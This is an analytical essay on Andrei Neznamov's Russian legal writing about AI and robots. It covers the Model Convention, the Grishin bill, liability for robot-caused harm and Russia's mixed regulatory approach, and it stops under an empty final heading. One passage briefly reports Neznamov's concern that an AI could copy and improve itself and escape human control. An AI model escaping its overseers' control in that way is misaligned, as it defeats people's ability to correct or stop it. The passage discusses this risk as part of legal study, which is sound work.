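# Andrei Neznamov's Russian legal scholarship on regulating artificial intelligence

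## Who is Andrei Neznamov, and what has he written on AI law?

Andrei Vladimirovich Neznamov is a Russian lawyer who has written about regulating robots and artificial intelligence since 2017. He holds a candidate of legal sciences degree, roughly equivalent to a PhD in law. He took up the subject at the international law firm Dentons, where he and a colleague founded a research centre, Robopravo. He now works for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled and develops its own AI systems. His publications include a draft international convention, two books he edited in 2018, and articles in Russian and English. He has also helped to write Russian policy, above all the National AI Strategy, the plan for AI to 2030 that President Putin approved in October 2019.

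### From Dentons to Sberbank

Early in 2017 Neznamov and Viktor Naumov, then colleagues at the law firm Dentons, set up the non-profit organisation Robopravo, according to the business news outlet RBC. The name combines "robot" with *pravo*, the Russian word for law. Naumov had earlier worked out the concept for the Grishin bill, a set of draft amendments to Russia's Civil Code on robots, with the investor Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of the internet company Mail.ru. Grishin made the bill public in December 2016. Robopravo reprinted RBC's report in its free monthly digest, *Информационный бюллетень новостей и публикаций о регулировании робототехники и искусственного интеллекта* (2017). Neznamov signed the digest as head of Robopravo and editor. Dentons supported the digest, and two of the firm's staff helped compile it.

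The November 2017 issue, which gives a fair idea of the centre's work, collected regulatory news, legal articles, interviews and the full text of the Model Convention, a 42-article draft of common rules for robots and AI by Neznamov and Naumov. A representative of the centre told RBC that the Grishin bill had prompted the convention, though the two texts hardly overlap. Neznamov spoke about robot law that month at an academic seminar, a robotics exhibition and a forum in St Petersburg.

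In *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, an interview with the regional news site Realnoe Vremya, he described the convention as an attempt to combine scattered proposals, from Isaac Asimov's fiction to a draft European charter on robotics, into one set of rules. He did not expect the United Nations to accept it unchanged. He called robots "an absolute boon" for the present and did not want law to hold the technology back. But he thought even a 0.000001 per cent chance of "strong AI" destroying humanity obliged lawyers to step in.

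By December 2019 Neznamov had moved to Sberbank. His article on the legal side of the National AI Strategy, *Правовые аспекты реализации Национальной стратегии развития искусственного интеллекта до 2030 года* (2019), lists him as executive director of a Sberbank centre that processed data for government agencies, founder of Robopravo, and senior researcher at the Institute of State and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences. At the institute he belonged to the section on information law and international information security.

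Nearly all his later posts have been at Sberbank. In 2022 he listed his affiliations as Sberbank's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Center, its AI centre in Vladivostok and that city's Far Eastern Federal University. By July 2024 he was a managing director and head of Sberbank's Center for Human-Centered AI. That October he moderated the opening session of a conference on AI and law at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, according to Bogdanovskaya, Vasiakina and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. He was still a managing director in October 2025.

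He also chairs the commission that oversees Russia's AI Code of Ethics, a voluntary code that companies and other bodies can sign. The commission works under the AI Alliance, an association of companies in the Russian AI market. Representatives of the signatories re-elected him at a meeting in July 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission for the Implementation of the AI Code* (2024). He told the meeting that more than 380 participants from 21 jurisdictions had joined the code in two years. He appears to have remained chairman of the commission and director of the Sberbank centre into 2026, as the AI Alliance's membership page *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, online in April of that year, lists him in both positions.

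### The layers of Russian law

Most of Neznamov's work deals with which kind of legal text should be used for which purpose. The Civil Code sets the general rules on who can hold rights, what counts as property and who pays for harm. Federal laws, which parliament passes, govern particular subjects and bind people and companies directly, while government resolutions supply the detail. Strategic planning documents, such as the National AI Strategy, set goals and tasks for the state but do not themselves bind private parties.

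The rules on driverless cars show how a policy goal is put into effect through these layers. One aim of the 2019 Strategy was an experimental legal regime, Russia's form of regulatory sandbox, in which named participants test a technology under temporary exemptions from ordinary law. Parliament created the general mechanism in July 2020 with Federal Law No. 258-FZ. In March 2022 the government used that law to issue Resolution No. 309, which lets a Yandex company test automated vehicles at set places in Moscow and elsewhere. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) trace these steps in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* and add two further, voluntary layers, technical standards and the Code of Ethics.

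Russia's national AI legislation and strategy are still changing. According to a law firm's note, *Закон об ИИ в России* ("The AI law in Russia"), a draft law on the foundations of AI regulation was published on 18 March 2026. The office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko has also announced that the government will soon update the National AI Strategy, as the city news agency Агентство «Москва» reported in *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*. The 2019 article discusses the strategy as it stood before the president amended it heavily in February 2024.

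### The publications, 2017 to 2025

The Model Convention of November 2017, written as a draft treaty, is the earliest of the main texts. Robopravo made the digest containing it available free in electronic form.

In 2018, Infotropic Media in Moscow published two books that Neznamov edited. *Regulation of Robotics: An Introduction to Robopravo* is by Vladislav Arkhipov and others. According to its subtitle, it covers the legal aspects of the development of robotics and AI technologies, so it is the more general of the two. Arkhipov, a legal theorist at St Petersburg State University, spoke alongside Neznamov and Naumov at the St Petersburg forum in 2017 and later joined the ethics commission.

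*New Laws of Robotics* is a 220-page survey of the "regulatory landscape", meaning the rules that other countries had made for robots and AI. Neznamov wrote it with V. V. Bakumenko, A. D. Volynets, E. P. Pobryzgaeva, K. M. Smirnova and E. V. Tytyuk. Volynets is probably the Dentons lawyer of that name who had helped with the digest. A year later Neznamov referred readers to the book for detail on foreign legislation. He cited both volumes for the point that some countries had gone beyond strategies and begun to pass norms of direct effect, which bind people and companies without further legislation.

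At the end of 2019, Neznamov wrote that Russian legal scholars had hardly studied the regulation of AI, and that most publications were either journalistic or confined to single problems in one branch of law. He had an interest in saying so, having edited two of the books in the field. But if he was right, the lack of Russian work to cite helps explain why so much of his early work collects and translates foreign rules. One exception he named was a 252-page monograph of 2019 on models for regulating robots and AI systems, with Naumov as general editor. Neznamov referred readers to it for a fuller account of the classification of national approaches that he used in his own article.

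That article, a commentary on the National AI Strategy, appeared in December 2019 in the journal of the Kutafin law university in Moscow. It is seven pages long, in Russian with an English abstract, and free to read. Neznamov sorts the world's approaches to AI regulation into three models and places Russia in the one that relies mainly on strategic planning documents. He then goes through the Strategy's definitions and principles and picks out measures that might require changes to legislation, including simplified pilot projects, open AI libraries and rules for storing datasets. The article is the only one of his main texts published under his name alone, so it is the safest guide to his own views.

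The next large work, *Global Atlas of Artificial Intelligence Regulation: Oriental Vector*, is also comparative and covers 31 jurisdictions and 16 international organisations. Chache, Dremlyuga and colleagues (2022), with Neznamov as fourth author, introduced the book in *System approach to the study of state policies and formation of ethics*, a short article in a mathematics and computing journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The Atlas compares legal systems by how far their regulation affects the development of AI in six areas: strategic planning, health care, uncrewed vehicles, personal data, public administration and ethics. Chache and colleagues call it the first systematic research of its kind. *New Laws of Robotics* had surveyed foreign rules four years earlier, so any novelty must lie in the common criteria that the Atlas applies to every country. A comparison based on how regulation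 affects technological development will rank countries differently from one based on how well regulation protects the people whom AI systems harm.

After the Atlas, Neznamov was editor-in-chief of a collective work on AI ethics, published on the AI Alliance's ethics site in January 2025 (Neznamov, Krainov and colleagues, 2025). It is apparently the White Paper that the alliance announced in July 2024 to answer practical questions about the ethics of making and using AI products. Its editors come from competing companies. Alexander Krainov, the scientific editor, directs AI development at Yandex, and two other editors work at Neznamov's centre at Sberbank. The book is professional guidance, not law.

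Neznamov published his most recent article, which is in English, on 16 October 2025 in *Legal Issues in the Digital Age*, under an open licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. His co-authors, Elvira Chache and Daria Churilova, also work at Sberbank. Most of the article's nineteen pages list Russian rules on AI, covering sandboxes, medical software, anonymised data, recommendation algorithms and standards. It is the best introduction to the subject for a reader without Russian. They also argue that Russia should regulate AI through a mixture of statutes, ethical codes and technical standards.

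### Author and drafter

Near the start of the 2019 article, Neznamov writes that he helped draft the National AI Strategy. In the first footnote, he adds that the article gives his personal expert opinion, not Sberbank's official position.

The Strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and, on particular tasks, produce results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. Neznamov, one of its drafters, stresses that they meant this definition for the Strategy alone, not for universal use. His account is firsthand evidence of their intent, and it is a reason not to copy the definition into a statute and treat it as settled.

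The same closeness leaves gaps in his account. He lists the items in the "final version" of the section on regulation, but he does not say which ones were dropped or who objected to what. He mentions consultations with many experts but reports none of their disagreements. The only regret he expresses in the article is about the state of legal scholarship.

His employer, Sberbank, also had a stake in the Strategy's contents. The Strategy's section on regulation begins by calling for favourable legal conditions for access to data, including data collected by government bodies and medical organisations. When he wrote his article about the Strategy, he was an executive director of the Sberbank unit that processed data for government agencies. Nothing in the article shows that he drafted that item or that the bank asked for it, and a lawyer from any technology company would probably have wanted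 the same. Still, his footnote only separates his opinions from the bank's, not his interests.

Robopravo had also been close to the legislature. Sergei Zhigarev, who wrote the foreword to the November 2017 digest, was a member of Robopravo's expert council and chaired the committee of the State Duma (the lower house of parliament) that planned to consider the Model Convention. Part of the parliamentary interest in the convention that the press reported at the time therefore came from someone already attached to the centre that wrote it.

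By 2025 Neznamov's writing discloses less about his own involvement where it matters most. In their history of Russian attempts at a general AI law, he and his colleagues attribute the Model Convention to a research centre and a 2018 study to Dentons, without mentioning that he had led the centre and worked at the firm. They also present the Code of Ethics as one of the supports of Russia's approach, without saying there that he chairs the commission in charge of it. Their description of the statutes is easy to check because they cite each one by number and date, but their praise for a system that relies on voluntary codes needs more caution. At the meeting that re-elected him in 2024, speakers credited soft regulation and self-regulation with letting the Russian industry grow quickly, and all three authors work for a company in that industry.

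## Should a robot have legal status, and who answers for the harm it does?

Neznamov has left open whether a robot could one day be a legal person, able to hold rights and duties in its own name as people and companies do. He allowed for the possibility in the Model Convention of 2017 and in a 2019 article on liability, but did not propose such a status in either text. The Grishin bill, written by two of his colleagues at Dentons, went much further.

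### Robot-agents in the Grishin bill

Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov drafted the bill for Grishin's company, Grishin Robotics, and printed it in full in *Искусственный интеллект и автономные устройства в контексте права* ("Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in the context of law", 2017). They define a robot as a device that can act, decide on its actions and judge their consequences from information about its surroundings, without full human control. The definition excludes programs with no physical body.

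Most robots would remain property. The bill introduces the robot-agent, a robot whose design suits it to commerce and whose owner has decided to let it take part. A robot-agent would have separate property, pay its debts from that property and enter contracts in its own name.

To create a robot-agent, the manufacturer would enter the model in a state register, and the owner would then publicly announce that a particular machine had started work in that role. Registration would be voluntary. The law would treat an unregistered machine's acts as those of its possessor, meaning whoever held it as owner, tenant or on some other lawful basis. The government would decide which kinds of business robot-agents could enter. If the machine's software could not resolve a legal dispute, the other party could trigger an alert, and dealings would stop until a human or company owner stepped in.

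Arkhipov and Naumov deliberately compared robots with companies. They relied on the theory that a company is a fiction created by law, with no mind of its own, so a robot would not have to be conscious to qualify for legal status. The comparison also brings in limited liability. Under the bill's article 127.3, the owner and possessor answer for a robot-agent's acts only up to the value of the property they have handed over to it, and the bill sets no minimum. The limit does not apply where the robot counts as a source of increased danger, the Civil Code category that covers cars. The possessor then pays under the Code's ordinary rule, without proof of fault. Both owner and possessor can avoid liability by proving that the developer, manufacturer or maintenance firm caused the problem, in which case that firm pays, again without proof of fault.

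Vasily Laptev (2019), in *Понятие искусственного интеллекта и юридическая ответственность за его работу* ("The concept of artificial intelligence and legal responsibility for its work"), pointed out that it is contradictory to make the owner and possessor answer for a robot-agent that has its own property and answers for its own obligations. The draft's wording supports his criticism, since the same assets seem to belong to the robot in article 127.1 and to its owner in article 127.3. A creditor therefore could not tell whose property to claim.

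The drafters conceded that the legal capacity of robots was probably not yet a pressing practical question, and they offered the text as a starting point for debate, not as a bill ready for parliament.

### What the Model Convention requires

Naumov wrote the Model Convention with Neznamov less than a year later, and it covers legal status in one sentence. Under article 29, robots may act in commerce as independent persons, and may even own other robots, if the applicable law expressly provides for it. This adds nothing to what states can already do. The convention also has no rule for deciding which country's law prevails, a gap that matters in an international text because a robot that is a person in one country could become property on crossing a border. Neznamov and Naumov may have had little choice, because there was no common practice to write down. RBC reported at the time that hardly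 any country had legislation on the status of intelligent machines.

Most of the convention, as Robopravo published it, deals with safety and conduct. Article 9 sets a rule of equal risk, under which nobody should face a greater risk to life or health from an activity that uses robots than from the same activity without them. It is one of the few rules in the convention that a regulator could test with numbers, for example by comparing the injury rates of driverless and ordinary taxis. But the article does not define the baseline, which could be the average driver or a careful and sober one. The rule also protects each person separately, so, read literally, it would forbid a pavement robot that added a small risk for pedestrians, even if replacing delivery vans with it saved several lives on the road.

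Articles 13 and 14 cover robots that could seriously injure or kill because of their design and purpose. The examples are medical robots, implants, highly automated vehicles and military robots. These robots need stronger protection against intruders, everyone involved must presume them dangerous, and public authorities must set and enforce requirements for them. Under article 14, such a robot may affect a person in a potentially harmful way only while another human directly controls it. This rule makes sense for surgical robots but fits badly with driverless cars, which pose some danger whenever they move and would no longer be driverless if a human directly controlled them. Neznamov and Naumov may have meant only harm that is part of a machine's function, such as a surgical incision, but they did not write that limit into the article.

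Article 16 also requires every robot to keep a continuous record of its operating conditions and actions, in a "black box" like an aircraft's. Article 17 requires a robot that physically interacts with people and is not under direct human control to have a "red button" that stops it at once on demand. The people entitled to see the black box are those responsible for the robot and the competent authorities. This list does not include an injured person, even though she will have to prove what happened.

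Article 28 makes a robot's developers, manufacturers and others involved in making it responsible by default for compliance with the rules on how robots operate. The same responsibility falls on anyone else whose actions can affect compliance, which might include an owner who skips an update. The article covers only who must ensure compliance. No article gives an injured person a right to compensation or divides the cost among several responsible parties.

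An article by Ruslan Ibragimov and Taisia Chirkova, published in the same digest as the convention, had already offered more detailed ideas about compensation. They wanted the person who trained a learning program to bear more responsibility the more the program had learned. They also suggested considering a ban on contracts that divide up liability, because manufacturers generally use them to shift all of it onto users.

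### The presumption of danger

Article 30 forbids developers, researchers and funders of AI from disregarding the view that the technology could have irreversible consequences for humanity and carry existential risks. Article 31 requires them to presume that any AI technology, existing or in development, is dangerous to people until proven otherwise.

In law, a presumption determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It needs someone to weigh the evidence, a standard of proof and a consequence for the side that fails to meet it. Article 31 has none of these, so it only describes an attitude that developers should adopt, and a developer could decide privately that its system was safe and carry on. Even the presumption in article 13 has more force, because it comes with authorities who must set requirements. Neznamov and Naumov could have given the job of weighing the evidence to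 the new international institutions that article 41 calls for, but they did not.

Neznamov explained the thinking behind these articles in his interview with Realnoe Vremya. He described two kinds of fear, which he attributed to other experts. The first is that an AI with no hostile aim breaks down while controlling something vital, such as a power grid, an aircraft or a nuclear power station. The second, which he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer James Barrat, is that an AI builds ever better copies of itself, becomes millions of times more intelligent than people and escapes their control. He said that even a 0.000001 per cent chance of such an outcome obliges lawyers to act.

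That figure is one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected loss of about 80 lives, not counting future generations. This is a reason to do something, which is all Neznamov claimed, but a legislator cannot tell from it how much to do or how much useful technology to give up. It is also hard to reconcile with article 31. If one chance in 100 million is enough to make a technology dangerous, no developer could ever prove that its technology is not dangerous, and the presumption would become permanent. Neznamov surely did not intend that, since he did not want law to hold technology back.

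His two examples also call for different rules. Black boxes, emergency stops and protection from intruders would help with a failing power grid, but it is much less clear that an emergency stop would work on a machine millions of times more intelligent than a person.

### Liability without robot persons

In 2019 Neznamov, by then at Sberbank, turned from catastrophes to the ordinary law of compensation. *It's Not the Robot's Fault!*, written with Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor who works on automated driving, compares how Russian and American law would treat harm by robots. Smith and Neznamov (2019) found the rules strikingly similar, although the courts work very differently, and concluded that existing law would "bend rather than break".

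They ask separately whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably and whether the machine performed reasonably. If a lorry swerves into an automated car at the last moment and no car could have avoided it, the car's manufacturer normally owes nothing, even if it was careless in some other respect. The exceptions are if it had advertised the car as crash-proof or if a court finds that sloppy software contributed. If the car swerves into a lorry that it failed to recognise in ordinary conditions, the manufacturer pays if it should have foreseen those conditions.

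Liability is difficult to assign when a careful manufacturer's machine performs badly. The manufacturer may have simulated billions of kilometres of driving and still missed the particular sunlight that made the car swerve. Under a rule based on fault, the victim gets nothing because nobody was careless. Smith and Neznamov discuss several solutions, including a duty to monitor and update products after sale, a return to strict liability, and courts that treat almost any failure as foreseeable, but they do not choose one.

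As an illustration, Smith and Neznamov sketch a scheme in which liability depends on a person's role, though they say quite different schemes are possible. A bystander who interferes with a robot pays only for deliberate or reckless harm. Users and maintenance firms pay for carelessness too. Developers and the companies that deploy robots pay whenever the machine performs unreasonably, however careful they were. Where the law requires insurance, the insurer pays for any harm and then recovers the money from whoever is liable.

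None of it requires a robot to be a person. The article makes two arguments against robot personhood and attributes both to Smith alone. The first is that machines have no clear boundaries, since an automated car could count as one system, a thousand separate control units, or a millionth part of a connected fleet. The second is that personhood would achieve nothing, because an engineer can correct a robot by changing its program, a fine would not improve it, and it has no money of its own to pay a victim. Smith and Neznamov add that legal personality usually serves to limit liability, as it does for companies. The liability cap in the Grishin bill is an example.

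In a footnote, they note that Neznamov was slightly more sympathetic to the idea that robots could in theory be legal persons, should the need arise, while Smith firmly rejected it. The footnote gives no reasons for Neznamov's view, which is consistent with article 29 of the convention but leaves Smith's arguments unanswered. The argument about money seems decisive to me for now, because a robot can compensate a victim only with assets that somebody else has given it, and the law could make that person pay directly.

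### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery company's robot misreads a pedestrian's movements on a Russian pavement, runs into her and breaks her wrist. The company had kept the robot's sensors clean, and nobody had kicked or hacked it.

Smith and Neznamov work through a similar case with a cyclist. Under their sample scheme, the developer or the company that deployed the robot would pay if the robot failed to interpret sensor data. The maintenance firm would pay only if it had left the sensors dirty. If a jogger had deliberately kicked the robot into the victim's path, the insurer would compensate the victim and then claim the money back from the jogger.

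Under the Grishin bill, liability depends on whether the robot is a source of increased danger, meaning that its design or software makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it. If a court finds that it is, the delivery company pays in full as possessor. If the court decides that a slow, light machine does not meet this test, the pedestrian can apparently recover only up to the value of the property that the company gave the robot, provided that the manufacturer has registered the model and the company, as owner, has publicly declared this machine a robot-agent. In either case, the company can try to shift the claim to the developer by proving that the software was to blame.

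The Model Convention would help her mainly before the accident. The robot should have had a red button and made her walk no more dangerous than a human courier would have. Afterwards, the company and the authorities could read the black box, and under article 28 the developer, and probably the company, would be responsible for any breach of the rules. She would have to seek compensation under national law.

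The Civil Code therefore applies, and it gives her three possible grounds for a claim. The general rule requires fault, and a defendant who took all the care the situation demanded is not at fault. The company took that care, so a claim under this rule would probably fail.

Article 1079, on sources of increased danger, imposes liability without fault. Its list of such sources includes vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity and explosives, but these are only examples, as Бидянова (2023) notes, so a judge can add a delivery robot. Laptev cites a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that defines the category by the impossibility of full human control, and he considers it obvious that intelligent robots and software belong in it. Smith and Neznamov are more cautious, writing only that the use of some such systems could conceivably qualify. Their caution is sensible, because Laptev's reading would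 put a robot vacuum cleaner in the same category as a lorry, but it leaves the pedestrian's best claim dependent on the judge. Smith and Neznamov suggest refining the Code's criteria with robots in mind as a useful first step, and in this case that would matter more than any decision about legal personality.

The third route is article 1095, under which the seller or manufacturer pays for harm from defective goods or inadequate information about them, whether or not it was at fault. The victim may choose which of them to sue and needs no contract with either. She would still have to show a defect, which is hard with software that works well almost all the time. The article covers only goods and services bought for consumer purposes, so a court might refuse to apply it to a robot a company bought for its business.

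The result changes again if the company was testing the robot under an experimental legal regime, with temporary exemptions from ordinary law. Federal Law No. 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 requires participants in these regimes to insure their liability for harm to people's life or health, or to the property of people or companies. It also provides for a commission to investigate an accident and give an opinion on who is responsible. According to a summary on the Odessky district's official website, each regime's programme must contain the insurance provisions, which apply to participating companies and sole traders.

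The insurance makes it more likely that the pedestrian will be compensated even if the company has no money, and the commission could spare her the cost of finding out why the software failed. Neznamov and colleagues describe the law in their 2025 article and trace it to presidential instructions that began in 2021. They do not explain whether the commission's opinion binds a court. By their account, the law does not decide in advance whether the developer, owner or user is responsible. It provides a way to look for the responsible party, but only within the experiments, so a pedestrian injured by the same robot in ordinary commercial use would have neither the commission nor the guarantee of insurance.

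### Laptev's three stages and a later view

Laptev largely agrees with Smith and Neznamov about the next few decades. In his view, robots remain property, the possessor and the manufacturer answer for harm, and Russian law already has the necessary rules. Unlike them, he expects robots with AI to become legal persons that answer for themselves from about the middle of this century, with their creators liable only when the robot cannot or will not pay. From the twenty-second century, he thinks AI could hold this status in virtual space, without a robot body.

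Laptev's argument is partly historical, since slaves were objects in law until they were freed and became persons. He also observes that a robot could already have the usual features of a business: a registration number, a defined line of work, assets (the machine itself has value), and exposure to penalties such as shutdown or reprogramming. But shutting down a robot does not compensate the people it injured, and after a serious accident the machine may be worth too little to cover the damages.

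Laptev's treatment of creators makes the problem worse. He borrows from criminal law the rule that accomplices do not answer for a crime that goes beyond what they intended. By analogy, a creator would not answer for a robot whose behaviour went beyond what the creator could reasonably have foreseen, even if someone died. This would cover a careful manufacturer whose machine performs badly. Under Smith and Neznamov's sample scheme, the developer pays in that case. In Laptev's second stage, the victim would have a claim against the robot and perhaps against its owner, but not against the firm that designed it.

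A more recent Russian article, *Defining 'robotics' for legal responsibility*, from 2024 or later, still focuses on the machine itself but is much more sceptical about treating robots as legal persons. It argues that legal status for robots makes sense only if it distributes responsibility better and the robot can pay, and that talk of complete autonomy is premature while people write the algorithms and supply the data. It proposes instead that liability should depend on the robot's degree of autonomy and on whether it acted alone or with a person. For devices that a human always controls, it is fairly easy to identify who is responsible, whether the developer, the maintenance operator, a user who broke the rules or an intruder who took control.

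Autonomy is relevant to who could have prevented an accident, but it is a less practical basis for dividing liability than the roles that Smith and Neznamov use. A delivery robot may steer itself along the pavement and hand over to a remote operator at each crossing, so it would change category several times in a single trip. The company that sent it out stays the same throughout, and a pedestrian can usually read the company's name on the robot.

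## Does Russia need a single AI law like the European Union's?

Neznamov's answer is no, although he gives it more as a description of Russian policy than as an argument. In 2025 he and his co-authors wrote with approval that Russia was combining narrower statutes with ethical codes and technical standards instead of copying the EU's single law governing AI across all sectors. Russia adopted its first AI law nine months later, but it covers only large models and does not yet set any penalties, so their description has mostly held up.

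### Three models in 2019

In his commentary on the National AI Strategy, which he had helped to draft, Neznamov compared countries by the relative "weight" of strategic planning documents and directly binding rules. He gave China and France as classic examples of countries that relied mainly on strategies, and he put Russia in the same group. South Korea led the countries that relied on binding rules, usually for one product at a time, such as driverless cars or drones. Some countries in that group had no AI strategy at all. The United States and the EU were moving towards a hybrid of the two approaches, with the United States regulating issue by issue and the EU comprehensively.

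He did not explain how to measure weight. This matters because France belonged both to the group that relied on strategies and, as an EU member, to the hybrid group.

Most of these countries have since adopted binding rules on AI. China issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. France must now apply the EU AI Act. South Korea passed a general law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, though several states have passed AI laws. Neznamov correctly judged where the EU was heading more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

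Neznamov's models now look more like stages than lasting types. A government can write a strategy quickly because the strategy binds no private party, and binding rules tend to follow. On this reading, Russia's place beside China in 2019 showed mainly that Russia had only just begun regulating AI. Neznamov came close to that view when he called Russia's choice understandable in a country with almost no AI-specific rules.

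### Risk in the 2020 Concept and in the EU AI Act

The government approved the 2020 Concept that August and told federal ministries to follow it when making policy and drafting rules. Its priority was to stimulate the development and use of AI. Ministries were to remove legal barriers, encourage self-regulation and codes of ethics, and involve AI developers in drafting the rules. They were not to restrict a product merely because it used AI. The drafters admitted that views on the right balance of interests differed considerably, and they left several disputed questions open, including liability and what to do when nobody can fully explain a system's decision.

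The Concept contains two tests for when ministries may restrict AI. Its list of principles allows restrictions where there is an objectively high risk of harm to the people involved, to human rights or to the interests of society and the state. A later passage allows them only where there is a high risk to people's life and health, and separately forbids uses that clearly threaten defence or state security. If a bank's software unfairly refused loans to applicants from one ethnic group, it would violate their rights but not endanger their lives, so a ministry could restrict it under the first test but not the second.

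Officials were to judge a risk by estimating the size and probability of the harm and comparing the harm with the expected benefits. This is a sensible approach to a new technology, but it gives a company little idea of what a ministry will decide.

The EU AI Act is also risk-based, so its rules get stricter as the possible harm from a use grows, but it assigns many uses to risk categories in advance. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, for example in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, if the provider meets requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to disclose that AI is involved, and the Act adds no duties for most other systems. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations.

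The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The proposal came a month after Neznamov's article and gives some support to his caution about large AI statutes.

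Neznamov has written little directly about risk-based regulation. In the 2025 article, he and his colleagues contrast countries that impose rigid constraints in areas of likely risk with countries that support innovation. They call the EU Act universal and comprehensive but do not discuss its tiers. This omission makes the Act look more restrictive than it is, since it leaves most AI systems unregulated. Neznamov cannot object in principle to sorting technology by danger, because the Model Convention set stricter rules for a category of high-danger robots. He seems to object to the EU putting everything into one law.

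### The case for a Russian mixture

Neznamov and colleagues support their account with a long list of rules already in force. Developers of medical AI must register it with the federal health regulator, which has up to 50 working days to decide, not counting clinical tests. Since 2023, websites that use recommendation algorithms have had to tell users and explain publicly how the algorithms work. A 2024 law lets the digital ministry require companies to anonymise personal data and upload it to a state system, where approved users can work with it. The voluntary measures include the Code of Ethics, a certification scheme called Intellimetrics and a programme to write 131 technical standards.

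With these rules, the mixture exists in practice, but it leaves gaps between sectors. Nothing on the list gives AI-specific protection to people whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan, so they would have to rely on ordinary law. The EU treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, and closing such gaps is the best reason to have a general statute.

The article also reports that Russia has launched 16 experimental legal regimes, most of them in transport and health care. In one, six companies are testing driverless lorries for three years on motorways including the M-11 between Moscow and St Petersburg. Participants can receive exemptions that affect other people, such as permission to process anonymised personal data without consent. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) reports that AI-assisted treatment under a regime is exempt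 from the usual requirements for ethics committee review. It also counts 13 of the 16 regimes as concerning unmanned vehicles, so the regimes provide very little evidence about AI outside transport.

A better test of the regimes is whether they lead to permanent rules, as the 2020 Concept intended. Russia has the most experience with them in driverless transport, but the permanent federal law there was still a draft when Neznamov and colleagues wrote, more than three years after the first vehicle regime began.

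Their comparison of the two versions of the National AI Strategy is weaker evidence. They count 28 regulatory tasks in the February 2024 version and nine in the original, but Neznamov's own 2019 article lists only seven in the original's section on regulation, so the count depends on what one treats as a task. It also measures what the state plans to do, and a longer list could mean that the government has become more ambitious or that it has found more problems. The content of the tasks is more informative. They write that the tasks are largely meant to give AI developers access to data, including anonymised health data, and to remove unjustified restrictions on large generative models.

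The last figure comes from surveys of people working on AI in Russia. The share who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. A government AI centre ran the 2023 survey with VTsIOM, a state-owned pollster, and the article gives no sample size or question wording. If the samples are comparable, the drop suggests that rules were not holding most developers back, which is a fair reply to anyone who says that Russian AI needs deregulation above all. It does not show that the rules protect the public, because the respondents were the people the rules restrict. It also does not show that regulation improved. Western sanctions after February 2022 made advanced chips harder to buy, and developers may have been more worried about that by 2023.

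### "Hybrid" and "horizontal"

In 2019 Neznamov used "hybrid" to mean a combination of strategies and norms of direct effect, and he did not yet class Russia's approach as hybrid. In 2025 he and his co-authors used the word to describe Russia's own approach, by then meaning a combination of statutes, ethics and technical standards. They do not mention the change in meaning. The new usage may come from official language, since they report that a government session under Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin in September 2023 also called for a "hybrid" approach.

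The 2025 meaning of "hybrid" is too broad to distinguish Russia from the EU, which also fits it. Companies can show that they comply with the EU Act by following technical standards, and the Act encourages voluntary codes for low-risk systems and requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes. The older meaning works better. Russia now has both a strategy and a growing number of binding rules for particular uses, which puts it close to where Neznamov placed the United States in 2019.

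The term "horizontal" causes more confusion. Lawyers normally call rules "horizontal" if they apply across all sectors and "vertical" if they are made sector by sector. The EU AI Act is the standard example of horizontal rules. Neznamov and colleagues, however, write that Russia has chosen a horizontal model instead of following the EU. A few pages earlier, they report that the world is wary of "universal horizontal legislation". Most of the binding rules they list, such as those on medical software and driverless cars, are vertical in the usual sense.

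They may mean that Russian policy as a whole reaches every sector, which is true of the National AI Strategy. Russia would then have horizontal goals and mostly vertical law. I think this is the most charitable reading of the article, and it is coherent, but a reader who takes "horizontal" in its usual sense will conclude the opposite of what the evidence shows.

### Gradual rules, standards first, or a general law

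Buryaga and colleagues, who work at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, largely agree with Neznamov. They want the state to add rules step by step. They think that no single federal framework law could at present cover so many different technologies, and that drafting one artificially would hold back development. They also borrow an argument from the legal scholars Yuri Baturin and Svetlana Polubinskaya that legislators cannot design rules for things whose workings nobody fully understands. That argument would also rule out regulating medicines whose mechanisms are partly unknown, but regulators approve such medicines on the evidence of trials, and they could demand tests of an AI system in the same way.

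Yulia Kharitonova (2024), a law professor at Moscow State University, argues in *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом* ("Principles for developing AI technologies and their legal enshrinement in Russia and abroad") that the narrower step of writing principles for regulating AI into legislation would be premature. Courts and officials have to rely on general principles where detailed rules are missing, so the wording of those principles matters a great deal. But the Strategy's principles, which grew from seven to 11 in 2024, are only advisory and have not been interpreted in depth, either in practice or in official guidance.

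She would instead start with technical standards. The state could certify software against them and later impose administrative penalties on developers who break the principles in them. She doubts that ethics alone will be enough, because developers are under pressure to cut costs and often treat a code as a checklist. She therefore favors stricter regulation than Neznamov does, though both oppose rushing into a general law. The Russian system that he describes in 2025 relies on voluntary certification and a voluntary code.

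Other scholars want a general law now. According to Buryaga and colleagues, A. N. Sukharev argued in 2021 for setting the general principles in law immediately and leaving technical requirements to by-laws, and A. V. Minbaleev took a similar view in 2022. Courts would then have principles to apply to the rejected job applicant's case while the technical details were still changing. Kharitonova's worry still applies, since courts could interpret a vague principle differently.

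### From the 2025 draft to the law of 2026

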